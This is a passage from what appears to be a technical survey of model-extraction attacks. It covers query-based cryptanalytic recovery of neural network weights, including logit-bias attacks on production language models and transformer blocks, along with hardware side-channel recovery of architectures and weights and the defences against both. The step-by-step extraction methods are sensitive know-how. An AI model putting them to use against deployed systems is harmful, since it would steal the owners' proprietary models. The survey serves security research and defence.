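| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

The first two rows show that the first weight is twice the size of the second. The third row shows that their signs are opposite, since weights of the same sign would have produced 0.09. The weights are therefore proportional to (2, −1), and because the crease passes through (1, 1), the bias on that scale is −1. The attacker cannot separate the factor 3 from the size of the weights, but the network gives the same outputs however the two are split.

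The attacker still has to find out which side of the crease the neuron is active on, because the reversed neuron, $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1+x_2+1)$, has the same second differences at (1, 1). With one neuron, a single query is enough to tell them apart, since $f(2,1)$ is 6 and the reversed neuron would give 0. This is much harder in a large network. Reversing a neuron changes the output only by a linear function, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$, and all the other active neurons contribute linear functions too.

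The attacker recovers the deeper layers in order. Once they know the first layer, they can calculate what the second layer receives, look for creases that the first layer doesn't explain, and repeat the measurement there. Errors in recovering one layer carry over into the next.

### Fully connected networks, with logits or labels

Researchers could recover logistic regression models exactly by 2016 and ReLU networks with one or two hidden layers by 2020, according to Liu and colleagues' work on convolutional networks. At the Crypto conference in 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the crease method to any number of hidden layers. Their attack was $2^{20}$ (about a million) times more precise than the earlier one by Jagielski and colleagues and used a hundredth of the queries. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) repeat this comparison in *Beyond Scalar Probes*.

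The attack's weak point was deciding which side of each crease was active. In deep networks it had to search through combinations of sides, and a layer of 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ of them. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with a test of one neuron at a time. They nudged the layer's input in the direction that affected the neuron most and checked on which side of the crease the output changed more. The running time then grew as a fixed power of the network's size, and they extracted a network with 1.2 million parameters. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) has since extended complete extraction to deeper networks.

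When a service returns only labels, the attacker has to work along the decision boundary, which is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. Carlini and colleagues used these bends in 2025 to extract networks from labels alone in polynomial time. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) objected that the attack's assumptions become unrealistic in deeper layers, where the number of queries needed to satisfy them can grow exponentially with depth. They proposed exploiting interactions between layers instead. The attack in *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, 2025) remains polynomial but recovers only some of the layers, and it requires a contractive network, one whose layers don't widen with depth.

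Throughout this work, the attacker could submit arbitrary real numbers as inputs, and the victim usually computed in 64-bit arithmetic. The networks were small; some were trained to classify digits or small photographs, and others had random weights. The first attacks assumed the architecture was known, but later ones also recover the widths of fully connected layers.

### Activations with and without a crease

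The crease method adapts fairly easily to other piecewise-linear activations. PReLU, for example, is a ReLU with a learned slope $s$ for negative inputs. At a crease the second difference becomes $a(1-s)|w\cdot\delta|$, so the attacker recovers the ratios between the weights as before but must also solve for $s$ in each neuron. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covers this case. In *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, Duan and Tang (2026) develop a lighter search for ReLU creases and say that it extends to other piecewise-linear activations. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider set of functions, including HardTanh, ELU and a plain step, but its procedure changes with the activation and with whether the attacker sees logits or labels.

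GELU is a different matter because it bends gradually. Near any input, a smooth activation $\phi$ gives

$$f(x+\delta)+f(x-\delta)-2f(x)\approx\sum_j a_j\,\phi''(z_j)\,(w_j\cdot\delta)^2$$

where $z_j$ is the number that enters neuron $j$. This causes two problems for the attacker. The signal now shrinks with the square of the step. If GELU replaces ReLU in the example above, the step (0.01, 0) yields 0.00096 instead of 0.06. The sum also runs over every neuron at every input, so there is no point at which one neuron's weights show up alone.

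Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) recover both weights and biases from networks that use GELU, SiLU and several other activations. These activations are nearly straight outside a narrow region around zero, so at a large enough scale they resemble piecewise linear functions. The attack combines this resemblance with higher derivatives. It covers networks in which each activation takes a single sum as input, which excludes gated units such as SwiGLU.

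The attacker can instead use the curvature itself. The second derivatives of one output form a matrix, the Hessian, which for a two-layer feed-forward network is a weighted sum of the matrices $w_jw_j^\top$. Choosing another output or input changes the coefficients in that sum but not the matrices, so the attacker can collect several Hessians and search for one set of directions $w_j$ that fits them all. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, tried this on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Estimating every second derivative at a single point takes $2\cdot64^2+1=8{,}193$ queries for a network with 64 inputs, and each reply covers all the outputs. Sixteen Hessians built from these replies were enough to recover the directions.

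The recovered directions had an average cosine similarity with the true ones of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. These values are far above chance but correspond to angles of about 20 degrees or more, so the recovery is much rougher than in the ReLU attacks. Hasan and Vassilev then held the directions fixed and trained the remaining parameters on further queries. With the copied part in place, the classifier agreed with the original on more than 92% of images. Because the rest of the classifier was the victim's own, this figure measures the damage from one imperfect part and is weak evidence of how well a complete copy would perform. The attacker also had to feed vectors directly into the feed-forward part of a chosen block and read its raw output, which Hasan and Vassilev suggest could happen where a provider splits a model across machines.

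### Convolution, pooling and unknown designs

As late as November 2024, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) wrote that cryptanalytic attacks could not target networks that weren't fully connected. Plain convolution turned out to add little difficulty. Each placement of the filter acts as an ordinary neuron whose weights are zero outside a small patch, so the crease measurement returns the filter's values surrounded by zeros. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2026) handled average pooling similarly, by writing each convolution as one large structured matrix, and its attack needed only the network's output labels.

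Chen and colleagues turned the extra creases that max pooling causes into a source of information. At each of them two responses tie, so the filter $K$ gives the same response to two patches $p$ and $q$ of the layer's input. The biases cancel, which leaves

$$K\cdot(p-q)=0$$

The attacker chose the input and has already recovered the earlier layers, so both patches are known and each tie gives one linear equation in the filter's weights. Eight independent equations determine a 3 by 3 filter on a single channel up to scale. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later sped up the label-only version of the attack for networks with max pooling. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step of a sequence.

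All these attacks on convolutional networks assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. In September 2026 Liu and colleagues removed that assumption by using information the attacks already produced. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each recovered vector has 784 entries. If only nine are non-zero, in a 3 by 3 block, the layer is convolutional with a 3 by 3 filter, because a fully connected neuron would fill all 784. The distance between neighbouring blocks gives the filter's step. The values inside the blocks show how many different filters there are and whether the picture's edges were padded. Vectors that cover two patches come from ties, and the pairs of patches that occur give the size and step of the pooling window.

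The method recovers the architecture from vectors that both logit and label attacks produce, so it works with either. In the experiments, it recovered the architecture of every tested model exactly, with only a few extra queries. However, the tested models all repeat convolution, ReLU and optional pooling in sequence, followed by fully connected layers. The attack therefore covers only some convolutional networks. It excludes ResNets and DenseNets, which have connections that skip layers, and ConvNeXt, which uses GELU.

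### The parts of a transformer

In a SwiGLU feed-forward block, each unit multiplies $\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)$ by a second learned sum, $u\cdot x$. The attack that Shi and Fu published in August 2026 starts from Hessians, which supply candidates for the direction of each gate vector $g$. It then compares the responses to $x$ and $-x$. With $z=g\cdot x$, half the sum and half the difference of a unit's two responses are

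$$\tfrac12\,z\,(u\cdot x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\,z\tanh(z/2)\,(u\cdot x)$$

Reversing the sign of $g$ flips the sign of the first expression but leaves the second unchanged. The attacker can therefore fit the sizes of the weights from the differences without knowing any signs, then find the signs from the sums by solving linear equations. GeGLU, which has a GELU gate, needs different formulas but follows the same stages.

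Shi and Fu tested the attack on trained weights from public Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. On six Qwen layers, with all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs, the median error of the recovered block was below one part in 100,000. On part of a Llama layer, the attack recovered the directions of all 8,192 gates. These runs used high-precision arithmetic. When the victim computed in 16-bit or 32-bit formats, the median error rose to between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no run reproduced all the stored weights. The attacker also queried the block by itself, and Shi and Fu say that deriving the block's responses from a complete model's output remains unsolved.

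Attention has neither ReLU creases nor a gate, but the attacker controls which tokens compete for weight. Suppose a sequence contains $n$ copies of one token followed by a different last token. Attention runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. In head $h$, if a copy has score $s_h$ and the last token has score $t_h$, the copies together receive the weight

$$\frac{n\,e^{s_h}}{n\,e^{s_h}+e^{t_h}}$$

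As $n$ changes, each head's share follows a curve of this form with its own constant. An attacker who measures the output for several values of $n$ can fit the sum of the curves, separate the heads and recover the scores. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) both base their methods on queries with repeated tokens.

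An earlier paper on single heads, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), had shown that queries cannot uniquely determine the parameters of several heads. For example, two heads with the same score matrix behave like one head whose values are the sum of theirs, so the outputs cannot be used to work out each head's share. Kim and Kim merge such heads and recover the merged form. For $H$ heads and vectors of length $d$, their algorithm takes exactly $4Hd^2-2H+1$ queries, each returning one number. With eight heads and $d=64$, that is 131,057 queries, just under four per parameter. The calculation is numerically delicate, and their implementation used 180-digit arithmetic.

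In November 2026, Lin and colleagues became the first of these groups to extract several complete transformer layers together. Zheng and colleagues report separating the layers by scaling the input. This probably works because normalisation removes the scale before each attention or feed-forward step, while the residual connections preserve it. As the input grows, each layer's contribution shrinks relative to the whole at a predictable rate, and this pattern contains the information about individual layers. Measuring the shrinking terms requires very precise outputs, which would explain the 128-bit arithmetic. The attacker also knew how the victim models encoded token positions.

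### A complete block in ordinary precision

Zheng and colleagues had to recover attention and feed-forward weights from an output that mixes the two. They began with sequences that ended in a zero vector. This makes every attention score zero, so each head weights all tokens equally and the attention output depends only on $M$, the sum of the heads' value matrices, and not on the score matrices. Adding copies of one token makes this output grow in proportion, while normalisation keeps the feed-forward network's input almost constant. The attacker can therefore recover $M$, one direction at a time, from the part of the block's output that grows.

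Next they sent single tokens. A single token receives all the attention weight, so an attacker who knows $M$ can calculate the feed-forward network's input and subtract whatever bypasses the network. This isolates the feed-forward network, which Shi and Fu had to assume was already accessible.

For ReLU networks, Zheng and colleagues train a network with twice as many neurons on the isolated inputs and outputs, and read the creases from its weights. They avoid the crease measurement here because rounding in 16-bit arithmetic swamps the effect of tiny steps. In effect, this stage uses functional extraction to recover the parameters. They prove that if the fit is exact, the wider network's creases include all of the victim's within the region covered. The attack merges duplicates and discards any creases that are not the victim's.

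The attacker recovers the individual attention heads last. An attention score is a product of two token vectors, so negating every token vector leaves the attention weights unchanged and only flips the sign of the attention output. The attacker can solve for that output using the model's replies to the original and negated inputs, together with the known feed-forward network. The attacker then separates the heads using short sequences designed to cancel all but one, and adjusts all the parameters together in a final fit.

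All 72 runs succeeded. The largest SwiGLU block had 1,049,088 parameters and took 0.26 queries per parameter in most formats, while the largest ReLU block, with 788,224 parameters, took 0.47. Less than one query per parameter was enough because each reply contains 256 numbers, so the attacker received between 65 and 120 numbers for every parameter.

The next table gives the errors for the largest ReLU block, next to the resolution of each number format.

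| Format | Relative gap between 1 and the next number | Error in the block's output | Largest error in one feed-forward neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (64-bit) | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| FP32 (32-bit) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 0.098% | 0.081% | 1.2% |
| BF16 (16-bit, wider range) | 0.78% | 0.66% | 3.1% |

In the 16-bit formats, the copied block's output matches the victim's about as closely as the format allows. Across all block sizes, output error never exceeded 0.11% in FP16 and 0.82% in BF16. The weights of single neurons are less certain, by up to 3%, but the copy is accurate enough for an attacker who wants a working block. Rounding alone evidently doesn't prevent this kind of extraction.

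FP16 rounding does prevent cruder versions of the attack. Suppose other neurons bring the output of the two-input example to about 8, where neighbouring FP16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. A step of 0.01 across the ReLU crease changes the second difference by 0.06, which is still detectable. A step of 0.001 changes it by only 0.006, which is less than the spacing. With GELU, the step would have to be nearly 0.03 for the change to equal the spacing. Larger steps help only up to a point, since they may cross other creases or pick up higher-order curvature.

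Abad and colleagues reduce the noise in another way. When one neuron switches, the slopes of all the outputs change together. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the matrices of slopes on the two sides of the crease, then

$$J_1-J_2=c\,r^\top$$

where $r$ has the direction of the neuron's incoming weights and $c$ describes its effect on each output. Every row of the difference is a multiple of $r$, so a network with ten outputs supplies ten noisy measurements of the same direction in one set of queries. Combining them improved the estimates, most clearly in 32-bit arithmetic. At lower precision the difficulty was telling whether a step had stayed on one flat piece.

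### How much of this is transfer

The attacks on transformers differ in what the attacker could see, in precision and in where the weights came from:

| Work | Target | What the attacker saw | Precision | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Vassilev | Smooth feed-forward part | Its own output vector | Unrounded, then rounded or noisy outputs | Trained vision transformers |
| Shi and Fu | Gated feed-forward block | Outputs of the isolated block | High, with some 16-bit and 32-bit tests | Trained language models |
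| Kim and Kim | Multi-head attention | One number for the last token | 64-bit outputs, 180-digit calculation | Synthetic |
| Lin and colleagues | Several transformer layers | Final vectors of all tokens | 128-bit | Synthetic |
| Zheng and colleagues | One complete block | Final vector of the last token | 64-bit to 16-bit | Synthetic |

All five let the attacker submit real-valued vectors, and each is built for an architecture the attacker knows. Zheng and colleagues also leave out positional encodings, which language models normally use to represent word order.

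Very little of this work runs an old attack unchanged on a new type of model, though plain convolution came close. Max pooling, smooth activations, gating and attention each needed new equations, although the new methods do cover several variants within a family. The newer attacks keep the general plan used in 2020, which is to find inputs that separate one component from the rest and then work through the network in order. That plan is good reason to expect further extensions, but it does not provide a ready-made attack on an architecture that nobody has analysed yet.

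The gap between synthetic and trained weights may matter less than the gap in access. Shi and Fu's results on Qwen and Llama suggest that training doesn't remove the structure the attacks need. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered close approximations of the trained weights of two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, for about a dollar's worth of queries. They attacked a cryptographic protocol that shows the user the model's intermediate activations in shuffled order, and the weights were easy to get once they had undone the shuffling. Ordinary services don't reveal intermediate activations at all.

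### The last layer of deployed language models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that recovered weights from commercial language models through the public interface, without using creases or real-valued inputs. For each prompt, a language model computes a final vector $h$ of length $d$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each of the $v$ tokens in the vocabulary, to produce the logits $z=Wh$. In the attacked models, $d$ was a few thousand at most, while $v$ was in the tens of thousands or more.

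The logits therefore cannot vary freely. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens, the final vector is $(p,q)$, and the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then every reply has the form $(p,\ q,\ p+q)$. All the replies lie on one plane, which an attacker can detect by collecting enough of them. In general, the attacker places the logits for $n$ prompts side by side in a matrix $Z$, with $n$ larger than $d$. Since $Z=WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the final vectors, the rank of $Z$ (the number of independent directions among its columns) cannot exceed $d$. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, shows how many directions stand out from rounding noise, and this number is the model's hidden width.

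The same factorisation gives the attacker $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible matrix, so the attacker learns the last layer up to a change of coordinates. No set of logits can determine $G$, because $(WG)(G^{-1}h)=Wh$.

The services did not return all the logits, but they returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's logit. An attacker could add a large bias $B$ to token $i$, which pushed it into the visible list, and compare it with a reference token $r$:

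$$z_i-z_r=\log p_i-\log p_r-B$$

Repeating this for other tokens recovers the logits up to a constant. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the complete last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000.

The attack stops there because the rank argument needs a linear layer whose output is wider than its input and visible to the attacker. An attacker who has $WG$ can compute the final vector for any prompt, in unknown coordinates, which is close to the output that Zheng and colleagues assume. The input is the bigger problem, because an attacker who can only type prompts cannot send the zero vectors or reversed tokens that the block attack depends on, and dozens of blocks lie between the prompt and the final vector.

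OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The attack needed the fewest queries when a single request could both bias a token and return its changed log-probability, and OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting reported log-probabilities. Such restrictions mean that recovering the logits takes more queries, but the logits still have the low-rank structure that the attack uses.

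The rank argument works when the last layer has more outputs than inputs, whatever the model class. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet turns 768 numbers into 1,000 logits, so a service that returned all the logits would expose the model's hidden width, as it would for a language model. ResNet-50, a convolutional network for the same task, turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000 logits. Its logits can fill all 1,000 dimensions, so factorising them would reveal nothing about the layer behind them.

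## Reading architectures and weights from hardware signals

An attacker who can observe the hardware a model runs on doesn't depend on what the model's interface returns. Every operation takes time, moves data and draws power. These signals can reveal the model's design and, with far more effort, its weights. The design is worth stealing even without the weights, because most methods of weight recovery start from a known architecture. (Recovering it from queries alone has worked only for fairly simple designs.)

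### From a signal to a list of layers

A model runs as a sequence of operators, such as convolution, pooling and matrix multiplication, and each leaves a different pattern in memory traffic and timing. ReLU reads every number once and writes the same amount of data back. Pooling over 2 by 2 windows writes a quarter of what it reads. A convolution takes much longer than either for the same amount of data, because it uses each number many times. The attacker runs known models on similar hardware, records these measurements with the operators' names, and trains a classifier on them. Given a recording of the victim model, the classifier lists the operators in order.

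This classifier can only choose from the labels in its training data. If GELU is not among them, it will label every GELU as something else, and the reconstructed network will be wrong even if the signal was clear.

DeepSniffer, one of the two hardware attacks that Hackett and colleagues ran in 2022, gives each step of a model's computation one of seven labels: convolution, ReLU, batch normalisation, pooling, concatenation, addition or fully connected layer. It chooses the label from the step's running time, the volumes of data read and written, and the ratio of input to output. Its best fidelity (agreement between the predicted and true architecture) was 0.71 to 0.78, depending on the GPU, for the convolutional networks DenseNet161 and ResNet18. Fidelity was between 0.12 and 0.20 for the two ConvNeXt models. The attack failed on RegNetY-400MF and was ineffective on the vision transformer.

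Hackett and colleagues blame DeepSniffer's missing labels. DeepSniffer has no label for GELU, which ConvNeXt and the vision transformer use, or for attention, which the transformer also uses. RegNetY consists mostly of ordinary convolutions, but it also contains gates that multiply each channel by a learned factor, and DeepSniffer has no label for these either.

The attack also failed on every model that ran in TensorFlow, including those it could identify in PyTorch, another software framework. TensorFlow launched extra GPU programs, so the classifier predicted networks that were too long. An attack of this kind can therefore fail when the framework changes, even if the victim's architecture stays the same.

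DeepRecon, the other attack, uses the processor's cache. The attacker runs a program on the victim's machine that shares the same copy of the TensorFlow library. The program removes a chosen function from the cache, waits, and times how long the function takes to load again. A fast load means the victim has just used it. Repeating this for eight functions gives a usage profile, which the attacker compares with the profiles of known models. DeepRecon therefore identifies models whose profiles are already known and does not reconstruct them layer by layer.

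It identified the DenseNet family with an accuracy of 0.835, but its accuracy in identifying a particular depth never exceeded 0.518. Deeper members of a family repeat the same operators in similar proportions, so their profiles overlap. Average accuracy across families also depended heavily on the processor, ranging from 0.316 on an Intel i5-3470 to 0.836 on an i7-6850K.

Hackett and colleagues then moved DeepRecon to a later version of TensorFlow, which let them test newer models. Accuracy generally fell because the attack could no longer track matrix multiplication. On one processor, the i7-3770K, it was unexpectedly high for ConvNeXt, RegNet and the vision transformer. The transformer result may be due to attention calling softmax in every layer, while a convolutional classifier usually calls it once, at the end. A few familiar functions may be enough to recognise a new design, provided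 the attacker already has its profile.

Other early attacks used different signals. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) recovered the structure of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet-101 from a GPU's magnetic field, and *DeepTheft* (2023) used the energy readings that x86 processors make available to software.

### Transformers on shared GPUs

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) identified transformers from power draw and temperature, which NVIDIA's GPUs report to ordinary users. In its scenario, a cloud provider divides one GPU among several customers. Each gets separate memory and processing units, but the sensors measure the whole card, so one customer's readings also reflect another's work.

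Transformers that translate text have a distinctive power trace. An encoder first processes the whole input sentence, and a decoder then produces the translation one word at a time. In a small test model, power draw rose to 6 watts while the encoder ran, then climbed in steps to 20 watts as the decoder's sequence grew longer. A small convolutional network drew a steady 27.5 watts.

For the main experiments, Chaudhuri and colleagues made 100 two-minute recordings of each model, at seven readings a second. They trained a classifier on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Averaged over five splits of the data, it identified the correct family for 89% of recordings from eight public language models and 85% of those from eight vision transformers. Within the families they tested further, it always identified the correct number of attention heads or layers. Running other work on the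 same GPU lowered accuracy only slightly.

These scores show that the classifier can recognise models it was trained on, but not that it could work out the design of a new one, because every model in the test had also supplied training recordings. The classifier got its perfect score for layers by distinguishing two Meta models, one with about twice as many parameters as the other. In the T5 family, the number of heads rises with the size of the model, so the classifier could have relied on total power use. Seven readings a second are also far too few to show individual layers. Vision transformers have no decoder, so they produce no staircase, which makes it more likely that the classifier was mostly measuring how heavily each model used the GPU.

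Chaudhuri and colleagues also built a substitute translation model with the recovered number of layers and heads. It scored about 93 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, with each of the three feed-forward network sizes they tried. Since getting this size wrong made so little difference, it is hard to say how much the recovered details helped. A substitute with the wrong number of layers would have been a useful control.

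### Architectures the attacker has not seen

The abstract of *TPUXtract* states that earlier side-channel attacks fail on previously unknown models. *TPUXtract* targets Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs models inside devices. It builds its reference signals during the attack instead of training a classifier beforehand. The attacker runs candidate layers on matching hardware and looks for the one whose electromagnetic signal best fits the next stretch of the signal recorded from the victim's device.

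*TPUXtract* recovers the settings of convolutional, depthwise convolutional, fully connected and pooling layers, and its test models included MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50. NC State, where it was developed, reports an accuracy of 99.91%. Because the attack works layer by layer, it can reconstruct a new arrangement of familiar layers, which a collection of whole-model profiles cannot do. The reported method covers only layers found in convolutional and fully connected networks. Attention layers would need their own reference signals, though there is no obvious reason an attacker couldn't make them.

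*Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware* (2025) also labels layers one at a time, and tests the method on unseen architectures and a second device. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) present ModelSpy, which reads a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. They report extracting complete architectures from several metres away, even through walls. According to Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*, ModelSpy recovered layer structure with up to 97.6% accuracy. Distance is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, at least for extracting architectures.

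### Guessing weights from power use

Weights are much harder to read, because the attacker has to detect differences in the data and not just in the type of operation. The usual method, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on ciphers. A chip computes each neuron's weighted sum one product at a time:

$$z_{i+1}=w_i x_i+z_i,\qquad z_0=0$$

When the new total overwrites the old one in a register, some bits flip, and more flips use more power. The attacker knows the input $x_i$, predicts the number of flips for every candidate weight, and picks the candidate whose predictions best match the power recordings. Suppose the weight is either 3 or 5 and the register starts at zero, so the number of flips is the number of ones in the binary form of the weight times $x_i$.

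| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Flips | Product if the weight is 5 | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (binary 11) | 2 | 5 (binary 101) | 2 |
| 3 | 9 (binary 1001) | 2 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 |
| 5 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 25 (binary 11001) | 3 |

The weight is 5 if power use peaks for input 3, and 3 if it peaks for input 5. But if the input were always 1, both weights would cause two bit flips, and no number of recordings could tell them apart.

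In November 2026, Qaiss and colleagues tested the limits of this method by simulating an attacker who knows the architecture and sees the exact number of flipped bits, without noise. The attacker recovers the weights in order, using each one to calculate the next running total. They compare results for three trained image classifiers, with the AES cipher as a reference point.

| Target | Layers with weights | Number of weights | Noise-free recordings needed |
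|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | – | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

An attack on the classifiers succeeds if the copy matches the victim's accuracy. Recovering every weight exactly is harder, and 150,000 recordings were not enough to do it even for the smallest network.

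VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth is the likelier reason for the large gap between them. Inside VGG-11, the number of recordings needed for a good approximation rose from 500 for the second layer to 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 for the next three. Qaiss and colleagues call this growth exponential, but the number cannot have kept doubling to the last layer, because that would have required about 256,000 recordings and the whole model took only 20,000. The evidence for a steep rise is strong, but three networks are too few to establish its exact form.

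### Why depth makes recovery harder

One cause is that the data become less varied in deeper layers, because a classifier gradually discards differences between pictures of the same thing and ReLU turns many values into zero. The attacker in the example above needed varied inputs to separate 3 from 5, and deep layers provide less variety. In the simulations, random noise images worked worse than natural photographs in nearly all layers, probably because photographs produce more varied activations in a network trained on them.

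Qaiss and colleagues found a partial remedy for convolutional layers. Each filter processes many positions in an image, so for each weight their attacker chose the position with the most distinct inputs. With 40,000 recordings, this method extracted VGG-11, while using one fixed position failed. The attacker doesn't have this choice in a fully connected layer. If a weight's input is always zero, its value affects neither the power use nor the model's answer.

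Rounding is the other cause. In 16-bit floating point, the two numbers nearest to 0.1 are about 0.09998 and 0.10004. If the running total is 8 and the input is 1, adding either weight gives 8.1016, because the available numbers near 8 are too far apart to preserve the difference. The register then contains the same bits for both weights, so even a perfect measurement cannot tell them apart. Qaiss and colleagues call this a collision. For the second weight in a sum, neighbouring candidates collided on about half the inputs, and the rate approached 100% late in long sums, where the running total is large.

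Collisions are a much smaller problem for an attacker who wants a working copy. If rounding hides the difference between two weights from the attacker, that difference often has no effect on the model's calculations either. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running totals returned to their original values within a few steps. ReLU also removes errors in negative values by setting them to zero. These effects explain how an attacker could use 5,000 recordings to reproduce the small network's accuracy without recovering all its weights.

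Partial recovery also helps the attacker. For all three networks, the attacker could keep the early layers that the method recovered and retrain the rest on labelled images. Retraining needed fewer images when more layers were correct.

Real measurements also contain noise. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) recovered parameters of convolutional networks from the electromagnetic signals of small GPUs. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in that work by reproducing it in simulation. With random weights and all earlier weights known, they recovered 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's. With a trained network and errors allowed to accumulate, they recovered 34% and under 2%, using more than 12 million recordings. So power analysis cannot currently extract a complete modern network, even a convolutional one, from a real device.

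### Whether the same limits apply to transformers

Qaiss and colleagues doubt that their method would scale to language models, which can have around a hundred layers. They did not test any language models, and the two causes they give may not apply equally.

Falling variability should affect a vision transformer that classifies images, since its task also rewards discarding detail. The argument is weaker for language models. They must choose among tens of thousands of next tokens, and most don't use ReLU, so fewer of their activations are exactly zero. Each weight is also applied to a different vector for every token in the prompt, and an attacker could choose the most informative position, as with image filters. Residual connections also preserve earlier information, but ResNet-18 has them and was still the hardest of the three networks to extract.

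Collisions depend on the precision of the running total. Qaiss and colleagues simulated 16-bit totals, but Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues found in *Kraken* (2026) that an RTX 4090 running the language model Llama 3.2 1B multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the products in 32-bit format. For two neighbouring weights to collide there, the total would have to be tens of thousands of times larger than the product being added, so rounding should hide far fewer weights than in the simulations.

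The GPU's matrix units add eight products before writing a result to the register, so the attacker sees only the combined effect of eight weights. Guessing all eight together would mean trying $2^{128}$ combinations. If the other seven products stay fixed, their sum is a single unknown 32-bit number, and the attacker must try at most about $2^{44}$ (18 trillion) combinations for each weight. But a user of a language model cannot hold those products fixed, because every token has a preset vector.

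In their experiment on Llama, Horvath and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights. They placed an antenna one metre from the GPU, behind glass, and made two million recordings. Out of 5,106 candidates, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. These rankings are good evidence that a language model's weights leak, but the attack is very far from extracting the model. In the same study, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer convolutional network, using a probe directly over a smaller chip and inputs that the attacker chose.

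An attacker may need only some of the weights. Many developers adapt a public model using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Horvath and colleagues point out that only the added weights are then secret. This reduces the attacker's work but doesn't make any single weight easier to read.

Two other recent attacks on language models recover text, not weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) infers output tokens from electromagnetic signals during the last layer's matrix multiplication. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) recovers text from cache activity while the computer converts tokens back into text, a step that follows every generated token in any architecture. Neither copies the model directly, but the recovered text could be used to train a surrogate.

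### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence in a data centre is to give each customer a separate machine. This stops both DeepRecon, which needs a program on the victim's machine, and the Energon attack, which needs readings from the victim's GPU, but it leaves capacity idle when a customer doesn't use the whole machine. Blocking access to the sensors is cheaper, though customers lose some ability to monitor their own work. After Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the Energon attack, NVIDIA said that operators should disable these readings for more security-sensitive uses. Neither measure stops an attacker with an antenna in the next room. Horvath and colleagues recommend metal shielding against this, but it helps less when the attacker owns the device and can open it.

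Uniform execution would hide the architecture by making different models produce the same pattern of work. The extra computation depends on the range of models to be hidden. For example, making a 6-layer model look like a 24-layer one would take roughly four times the necessary computation. The weights would remain exposed because the data in the registers would still vary. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest making several smaller variants of a model and choosing one at random for each request, which would blur the pattern without padding every model to the largest size.

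Engineers can protect weights by masking, which splits each secret value into random parts so that no single part reveals it, or by shuffling the order of calculations. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) explains that owners of existing chips can't easily adopt either, because masking needs specialised circuits or low-level instructions, and shuffling is designed for chips that perform calculations one after another, while GPUs and TPUs perform many at once.

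Their alternative defence works on an unmodified Edge TPU. They train several versions of each layer, with different weights but similar behaviour, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every input. The chip cannot skip the unused versions of a convolutional layer, so it computes all of them and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. Their measurements show that this adds a lot of computation.

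| Protected model | Versions per layer | Inference time | Model size | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 2 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | +0.6 points |
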